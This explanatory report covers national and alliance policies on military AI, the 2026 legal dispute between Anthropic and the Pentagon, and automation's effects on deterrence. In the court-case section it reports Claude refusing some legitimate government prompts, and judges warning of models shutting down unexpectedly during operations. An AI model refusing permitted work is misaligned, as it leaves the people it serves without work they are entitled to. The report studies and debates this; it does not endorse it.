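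The policy is based on five principles, covering people, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. These are mainly declarations, which JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication that the ministry issued in November 2024, turns into instructions for the people who build and buy AI. Its first part is a directive that defence staff must follow, and it requires, for instance, each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The Cove gives JSP 936's standard as "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 applies to AI in general, so it covers decision-support software, which the American directive probably does not.

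Britain has also told the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) points out that the government defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. This makes the promise nearly circular, because if officials decide that setting a search area is enough involvement, the weapon is not fully autonomous and the promise does not cover it.

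Andy Burnham's new government is moving quickly on military AI. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed in September. The Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces apply their policies.

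JSP 936 already contains instructions on assurance, so the complaint is presumably in part that outsiders cannot see whether anyone follows them. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry that does not count the civilians its strikes kill has little basis for judging whether those strikes met the standard of appropriate human involvement.

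### NATO and Australia

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in July 2024. Five closely follow principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and the sixth is lawfulness. Both sets of principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and NATO's adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Other principles call for testing throughout a system's life and for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

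NATO cannot punish a member for ignoring the principles, even though the word "shall" makes them sound like orders. The principles guide NATO's own projects and give members a common vocabulary. They have practical force when a government turns them into its own rules, or when a project manager writes them into a contract.

Australia's Department of Defence set out its AI policy in March 2026. Systems must be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk. The lawfulness requirement is the hardest to evade because Australia belongs to Additional Protocol I and must review new weapons regardless of its AI policy. But The Cove's article found that the policy had not yet become a standard for an officer with a recommendation on the screen and 90 seconds to decide. It also raises the question of whether lawyers should review decision-support software again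 when the supplier updates or replaces the model.

According to The Cove, Australians fighting alongside allies in practice use whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, but they still answer to Australian law. An Australian commander could follow the on-screen procedure exactly and later find that it did not satisfy Australian rules.

### France, Germany and European money

In 2019, France became the first EU member to publish a defence AI strategy. The Lieber Institute describes it as fairly light on governance and focused on developing AI quickly. France wants to prohibit "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people take measures throughout the weapon's life to keep sufficient control of it, including when they program it and define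 where it may operate.

France gives up very little by prohibiting weapons that operate completely outside the chain of command, because few armed forces would want them. The decisions that matter in practice concern partial autonomy, where France lets the degree and timing of human control depend on the system, the context and the mission.

Germany's language is firmer. Its government maintains that people must make decisions over life and death, and the Lieber Institute reports that guidelines for the German armed forces reject lethal systems that are not under meaningful human oversight. Germany, too, lets the necessary degree of control vary with context. Its national security strategy does not mention military AI.

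Europe's most enforceable rule on autonomous weapons may be a funding condition. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, but the European Defence Fund will not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. A company that wants a grant has to satisfy officials that its weapon meets this condition, though it can still build one that doesn't with national or private money.

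European forces also depend heavily on American cloud services, chips and software. The Lieber Institute doubts how far these forces can enforce their own standard when they did not build the components. A French or German officer may have a clear duty to understand a system without having the right to inspect the part that chooses the target.

### What China has published

In a December 2021 position paper, the Chinese government called on states to keep weapons under human control, use military AI prudently and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The words "human control" make China's position sound stricter than the American one.

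A working paper that China submitted to the CCW talks in July 2022 is more exact and much narrower. It describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected. China apparently means that a weapon must have all five features. The jammed munition would not fit this description, since it stops after 30 minutes and learns nothing in flight, and neither would most weapons that any army would want.

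These papers are declarations to other governments. Any binding orders on how Chinese commanders use AI are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with Directive 3000.09.

Chinese military writing has a different emphasis. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon, and officers and scholars have written extensively about AI that speeds up command and directs swarms of drones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese-language articles by Sam Bresnick of the Washington research centre CSET, found that experts also worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. American officers have mostly the same worries. However, articles by Chinese experts are not official policy, and some may be written to win funding or please superiors.

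### Professionalism, cohesion and deterrence side by side

| Policy | Professionalism | Cohesion | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Certified training, legal review, "appropriate care" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US AI strategy and related statements, 2026 | Skill in using AI | A revived "warrior ethos" | Speed and technological superiority |
| British policy, 2022, and JSP 936 | Named responsible officers, assessment of risks | People first, human-machine teams | Not among the five principles |
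| NATO's principles | Judgement, care and clear responsibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Australian policy, 2026 | Lawful use and proportionate controls | Not among the three requirements | Not among the three requirements |
| Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 | Human control | Not a theme | A warning against seeking absolute advantage |

Professionalism is the only one of the three ideas that the rules turn into specific duties. The American directive is the most specific, requiring the services to train and certify operators and to review the training periodically. An inspector could check the certificates, but it would be harder to check that an officer exercised "judgment and care", as the Pentagon and NATO put it, on a particular occasion.

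The 2026 American strategy uses a different idea of a professional. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, Hegseth wants "AI fitness standards" for the whole force and units to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they wrote them. Fluency with the tools is a professional skill, and an officer who has used a model for months probably knows more about its faults than one who has read a warning. But a unit can meet an adoption target without anyone learning when to reject a recommendation.

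The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) takes the older view that "autonomy absent accountability erodes trust", and calls trust the foundation of the profession. This is a non-binding opinion in an army journal.

These policies hardly mention cohesion, and none directs commanders to check whether a platoon is still cohesive after software takes over half its work. There is also little research on the subject. British policy comes closest to addressing it. It makes teams of people and machines the default way to adopt AI, and its principle on people requires officials to consider the effects on everyone a system touches, including service personnel. But it mainly concerns how people are treated, and members of a unit can be treated well and still lose their bonds with each other.

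Cohesion among allies gets more attention, usually as interoperability. Shared principles should make it easier for one country's officers to rely on another's software. The Australian case shows that sharing software may also mean accepting the other country's judgement about how much checking is enough. None of the policies links accidents to professionalism and cohesion as directly as Gallego's letter, which lists the professionalism of American personnel and a network of trusted allies among the things that an accident could damage.

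American decisions will still affect cohesion. According to Vincent, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command planned to instruct the services by December 4 on new career fields for robotics. An infantry company's cohesion will probably depend more on whether robot operators live and train with it or in a separate organisation than on any statement of principle.

Deterrence is prominent in strategies and speeches but absent from the American directive and NATO's principles. U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* ties the Department of the Air Force's AI plans to "reestablishing deterrence through technological superiority". Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, launched the Replicator programme seven months later to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems and offset China's advantage in mass. Xi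 Jinping's report to the 2022 Chinese Communist Party congress listed both a strong system of strategic deterrence and faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities among its aims.

A drawback of this separation is that some officials can write safeguards without explaining how they affect deterrence, while others can promise deterrence without explaining how much time a person will have to decide. The approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent quotes it, includes "winning the cost exchange" but does not mention judgement. The command's first staff will read the mission statement to learn what their superiors value, even though no such statement can cover everything.

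### Does responsible use speed adoption?

Officials often argue that responsible use builds trust and that trust speeds adoption, so safeguards put a force at little or no disadvantage. Britain's 2022 policy presents its principles as enabling the use of AI rather than constraining it, and the White House draws a similar connection.

Senior officers in Lushenko's survey trusted regulated systems somewhat more, which is some evidence that rules create trust. But the officers did not have to decide whether to use any of the systems.

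The evidence that adoption depends on this kind of trust is weaker. Maven spread quickly even though the Pentagon published no error rates and cut most of the staff at its civilian protection centre. Orders, budgets and a useful product seem to have been enough. Soldiers also have less freedom than customers to refuse software they distrust.

Trust may matter more to people outside a commander's authority. Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018, and an ally that loses aircraft to an American drone can close its bases. For these groups, safeguards could well prevent delays, but only if the groups can see them. Officials who will not name a single weapon they have reviewed give these groups little reason for trust.

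The argument also leaves out what happens when a system turns out to be bad. One branch of the flow chart in Directive 3000.09 ends in "Do not develop or field the system." Reviewers who do their job should reject some weapons, which will slow adoption. If trust is calibrated, it will also be low for an unreliable weapon. A force that expects safeguards always to speed up adoption will be tempted to drop them the first time they fail to do so.

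### Can "appropriate" rule anything out?

Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without removing its ambiguity. Almost any arrangement can meet such a standard. An official can call a 20-second review appropriate to the pace of the war or, if nobody can intervene after launch, point to the judgement exercised beforehand. The term "context-appropriate" doesn't make the standard clearer, because it means only that the answer depends on the situation.

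The criticism is right about the word "appropriate" but too harsh on the directive as a whole. The maker of the quadcopters near Bakhmut said that everything they saw would be killed. An American official could call the decision to release them an appropriate use of judgement, but would find it much harder to show that the design accounted for risks to people who were not targets, as the senior review requires. The detailed rules can exclude a weapon even when the general standard cannot, but only if the weapon goes through the review and the reviewers are willing to refuse it.

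The United States replies that no single threshold could work. According to the Lieber Institute's account of the US position, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city. Ramos makes a similar distinction between the open sky and a city street.

For example, a missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. A rule that gave a person 60 seconds to deliberate before every engagement would leave about 23 seconds to detect the missile, fire and hit it. If governments shortened the minimum to five seconds to save the ship, the same rule would let a person decide in five seconds to bomb an apartment block.

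This rules out a single threshold for all decisions, but not a set of thresholds. The Cove's article proposes a grid that sorts decisions by five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure, published at a suitable classification level. Many cells would probably be empty or identical. The Lieber Institute's article similarly suggests minimum review procedures and stricter control for the riskiest functions.

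The Pentagon already sorts weapons into categories when it decides which ones need senior review. If it can write one rule for a gun that defends a base and another for a drone that hunts targets, it can also set a minimum time for checking a building in a town. Armed forces could still object that war does not fit into fixed categories, and that an enemy who learned the minimum review time could exploit it. Keeping the time secret would partly address the second objection.

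## When AI suppliers restrict military use

An armed force can set its own minimum review times, but it buys much of its software from companies that have their own rules. A supplier far from the battle can affect a commander's decisions. In 2026, a dispute over that influence reached two American courts.

### How a supplier shapes a decision

Suppose an air force's staff use a language model to prepare options for striking a missile store. The contract sets out what the buyer may do with the model, and often refers to the supplier's usage policy, a list of forbidden uses. Neither document changes the software, so an analyst who makes a forbidden request may still get an answer, and the supplier may never find out.

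Training a model to refuse certain requests does change the software, so the model keeps this behaviour wherever the customer runs it. It can also refuse legitimate users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An outright refusal is easy to notice, but if a model lists three ways to strike the store and leaves out a fourth, the commander may never know.

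Updates can change which targets a model ranks highly or which requests it refuses. A supplier can also withdraw its service, and that threat grows as staff build more of their work around one model.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state needs "decision sovereignty", meaning control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model or reviewer handles each task, when to change versions, what the system refuses or passes to a superior, what it records, and who gives final approval. Requiring a person to approve every strike gives the state only the last of these. If the supplier controls the rest, that person is in the loop but chooses among options the supplier has shaped.

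Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. Software owned by the state would send requests to any of several models, apply the state's own rules and keep the records. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it, and they are promoting a design whose inner workings they keep secret. Replacing a model also sets analysts back, because they must learn where the new one goes wrong.

A state can have decision sovereignty without meaningful human control. For example, a government could own every part of its targeting software and still approve each strike in 20 seconds. A supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons reduces the state's sovereignty, but it may increase human control.

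### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not then see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

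That autumn, during talks about a new Pentagon AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither of the prohibited uses. It objected to a company having the power to forbid them.

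On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

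Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the memo justifying the designation. In it, he accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. On March 4, the day Anthropic received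 the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

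Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
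| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Was Anthropic a risk under the law? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
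| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Effect | Voids this designation, and blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including when contractors supply it |

Both rulings can therefore stand. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may do other business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

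The courts also stressed different facts about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later argued that it might sabotage a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

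*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority emphasised Claude's trained refusals, which had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

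A model can refuse a request without any connection to its maker, so both descriptions can be right. But other companies also train their models to refuse requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority's best answer is that judges are poorly placed to overrule the Pentagon on whether it can trust a supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

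On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

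### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and published parts of it. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

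This clause depends entirely on other rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each engagement, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. If so, the Pentagon could not weaken the clause by rewriting the directive.

OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved. A model in the cloud cannot guide a munition that has lost its link, but it could choose the target before launch.

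The arrangement may also give OpenAI more practical power during an operation than Anthropic had, because a company that runs the safety software can block a request as it arrives. The Pentagon may have negotiated protection against this in unpublished parts of the contract. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

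### Should the government or the developer decide?

The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* points out that voters elect the Congress that writes the laws and the president who commands the armed forces, but they did not elect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If a company can forbid lawful uses of its model, military policy depends partly on who runs the company with the best model. People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object if a chief executive refused to help defend a particular ally.

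The other part is practical, because a commander with missiles approaching cannot call a company and ask for an exception. Even if the company always agreed, staff could not count on its answer when planning. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon.

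These are good reasons not to buy a system on such terms but weaker reasons to punish the seller, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, although Lin thought they probably could.

Deferring to the law also works only if the law addresses the use in question. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Most of the specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can revise, so outside the law of war, a standard of "any lawful use" largely lets the Pentagon set its own limits on these weapons.

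Anthropic's case for the weapons restriction is mainly about reliability. In its complaint, reproduced by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), the company states that it had never tested Claude for either prohibited use and was not confident that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. A company may refuse to supply its product for a use it considers unreliable or unsafe, and this does not give it a veto over military operations.

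But the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic about how Claude performs in military work. The Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each version themselves, and Anthropic neither supervises the tests nor sees how soldiers use the model. If those tests eventually showed that Claude made fewer mistakes than people did, the argument from reliability would be much weaker.

Concern about reliability also explains only part of the objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but a system that worked perfectly could threaten privacy even more. The company acknowledged that dropping the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". It is entitled to refuse work for that reason, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

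### How much control a contract gives

Anthropic's restrictions probably did little to keep people in control of targeting. Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce through the technology. Without access to the Pentagon's prompts, it could learn of a violation only from someone else. It could then complain, sue or stop supplying new versions, none of which would halt an attack already under way.

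The weapons restriction also covered only lethal autonomous warfare. The terms seem to have allowed Claude's reported work on target lists in the war with Iran as long as people approved the strikes, however quickly.

Such restrictions are also fragile because the buyer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did on the day it broke with Anthropic. A company that wants similar limits now has to refuse a standard Pentagon clause, and after the September ruling it may also fear exclusion from other contractors' military work. Human control is partly meant to protect civilians, but they have no say in these contracts. A family living beside a compound wrongly listed as a target cannot sue for breach of a usage policy and may never learn that the policy existed.

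Contracts could do more for human control if the buyer set the conditions. A defence ministry could require error rates for each version of the model, the right to keep an old version, a visible notice whenever the model refuses part of a request, and a log of how long people spend on each review. These terms would support decision sovereignty as well as human control. They would also produce much of the missing evidence on whether approval works, if the ministry collected it and let outsiders see the results.

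## How automation strengthens or weakens deterrence

The time a force spends on human review also matters to its opponents. A government considering an attack will want to know how quickly the other side could hit back and whether anyone there would give the order. Automation can change both answers, sometimes to the defender's disadvantage.

Strategists usually divide deterrence into capability, credibility and communication. A force needs the means to respond, and its opponent has to believe that it would and know which actions would bring a response. Automation can strengthen capability because software reacts in seconds, and if copies of it run in many places, an attacker cannot prevent the response by killing one commander or cutting one cable. It can also strengthen credibility, because fear of the consequences cannot stop software from responding. But automation can weaken communication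 if the software misreads an opponent's signals or acts before leaders have decided what to do.

### When does an automatic response deter?

Suppose an attacker gains 10 by seizing an island and loses 40 if the defender answers with missile strikes. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker keeps the island either way. If the chance of an answer is p, the attack is worth

10 − 40p,

which is below zero when p is above 25%.

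At first, only the defender's president can order a response. The attacker thinks there is a 60% chance that the missiles will still work when an order reaches them, and a 40% chance that the president will give the order. The attacker therefore puts the chance of a response at 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, which makes the attack barely worthwhile.

The defender could install a system that detects an attack and fires without an order, which raises the chance of a response to 90%. But the system might also fire when nobody has attacked. If that risk is 1% in each crisis and the crises are independent, the chance of at least one false response in 20 crises is

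1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Another option is to leave the decision with the president and hide the missiles better. If that raises the missiles' chance of surviving to 90%, the chance of a response is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The table assumes that a president would respond to a false alarm in one crisis out of a thousand.

| Arrangement | Chance of a response | Value of the attack | At least one false response in 20 crises |
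|---|---|---|---|
| President decides, exposed missiles | 24% | +0.4 | 2% |
| Automatic response | 90% | −26 | 18% |
| President decides, hidden missiles | 36% | −4.4 | 2% |

Hiding the missiles is enough to deter an attacker who calculates this way, although automation makes the attack look far worse. Real attackers misjudge their opponents, so a defender may reasonably want a wider margin. But if an attack and a false response are equally bad, the automatic system is worth having only if it prevents about one more attack per hundred crises than hiding the missiles would.

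False responses also weaken deterrence directly. An attacker who holds back still loses 40 if the system fires by mistake, so deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the chance of a response. The increase has to exceed 25 percentage points. A 1% risk of a false response hardly matters. But if the attacker in a crisis saw a 70% chance of being fired on even if it held back, a 90% chance of a response to an attack would not deter it, because the difference would be only 20 points. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking on deterrence, made the same point when he argued that a threat to shoot works only if it comes with a believable promise not to shoot someone who stops.

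### Commitment and threats that leave something to chance

Schelling was trying to solve a problem of credibility. An opponent may doubt that any sane leader would answer an attack if doing so would bring nuclear retaliation. One solution is commitment, which means giving up the choice not to respond. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

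An automatic military response can deter an adversary in the same way that a driver in a game of chicken can make the other driver swerve by throwing out the steering wheel. The tactic works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and can still swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at once, they crash, and two states that both automate their responses run the same risk.

Schelling's other solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two mountain climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But if the climber moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in before it happens. Governments can create a similar risk by putting forces on high alert or letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons. Because the danger of an accident is part of the threat,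 some leaders might see a 1% risk of a false response as useful.

A state that pressures an opponent by raising the risk of war can usually lower that risk once the opponent concedes. An automatic system that leaders cannot quickly switch off keeps the risk high even after a concession, which gives the opponent less reason to make one. Features that make an automatic response hard for an opponent to disable can also make it hard for leaders to call off.

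### Are automated threats more believable?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested Schelling's idea on the British public and members of Parliament. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch or a computer would launch automatically.

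In the first experiment, 800 members of the public put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher, when the computer was in charge. About 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat that left the decision to Putin. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that the computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

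The 117 members of Parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a launch at about 39% for each threat and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

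This is some evidence that automation can make a threat more effective, but the effect on the politicians was small, only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin's system was on. The hardest part for a real government would be convincing its enemies that a computer would launch and that nobody would override it. Explicit nuclear threats also had a drawback for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, so a state might win a crisis this way and later face a better-armed opponent.

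### Signals at machine speed

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran a wargame in which both sides used autonomous systems. The researcher Yuna Wong describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting spread until people died, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated the conflict in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

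RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, where the conflict grew because actions affected the opponent in ways nobody had intended or foreseen. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, a mild version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Crewed systems seemed better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, although allies would not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

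One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible and how it might start, but not how likely it is, because other players might have chosen more cautious settings. The designers also decided how the imaginary machines would behave, and real ones could behave better or worse.

The game's lesson about communication is easier to generalise. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If an enemy ship turns slightly away and switches off its fire-control radar, a captain may take this as an offer to stop, while software that classifies ships and predicts their tracks may record only a new heading. Autonomy settings are also hard to use as signals, because the enemy cannot see them and may learn of a setting only when the system fires.

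An opponent hit by mistake cannot see what caused the strike, and people can create this confusion as well as machines. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy had a plan to bomb the air defence sites in reply, but he had time to wait. If the American reply had been automatic, the officers could have started a war that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted.

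The danger is greater when automated systems on both sides react to each other. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a fleet could not be reversed. An armed force can test its own system for years without learning how it will interact with the enemy's, because it cannot use the enemy's software in the tests. In a 2021 paper, the Washington think tank CNAS warned that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, leaders could lose control over escalation and find the war harder to end.

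### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Replacing people with machines might also make crises calmer. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether losing a crewed aircraft leads to a stronger response than losing a drone.

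The study put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to advise a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. All other details were the same.

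All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. An Army colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and some of their members joked about sending Katunia a bill. These teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

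Seven teams are a small sample, but the result is some evidence that the type of aircraft mattered. If it made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. The games are much weaker evidence of how big the difference is. Even if half of all teams would propose strikes after losing a drone, all four teams that lost one would hold back about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

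Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Lin-Greenberg used the games to learn the reasons for such choices and the survey to measure them. All the participants had ties to the US military, and civilian leaders, who worry more about voters, might choose differently.

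These drones had remote pilots, so the study shows the effect of having nobody on board, not of letting software decide. An autonomous drone that fired first might cause more anger, or more doubt about whether anyone meant it to fire.

Restraint after the loss of a drone also has a drawback for deterrence. Opponents will shoot down drones more often if doing so has few consequences, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. In later work, described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Schelling explained how putting soldiers at risk can strengthen deterrence when he wrote about the American garrison in West Berlin. The garrison was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but it was there so that its soldiers' deaths would force the United States to fight. A garrison of robots could shoot just as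 well, but it would be a weaker deterrent because its loss would put less pressure on the United States to respond.

### False alarms and the Soviet Perimeter system

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a computer error and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If he had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation with only minutes to think.

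The Petrov case is the standard argument for keeping a person between a warning and a launch. It shows that a person can catch an error that an automatic system would have acted on, but not that people usually will. Petrov distrusted the warning system, while an officer who had seen a better one give correct reports for ten years might have believed a false alarm. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, other people would still have had to decide whether to launch.

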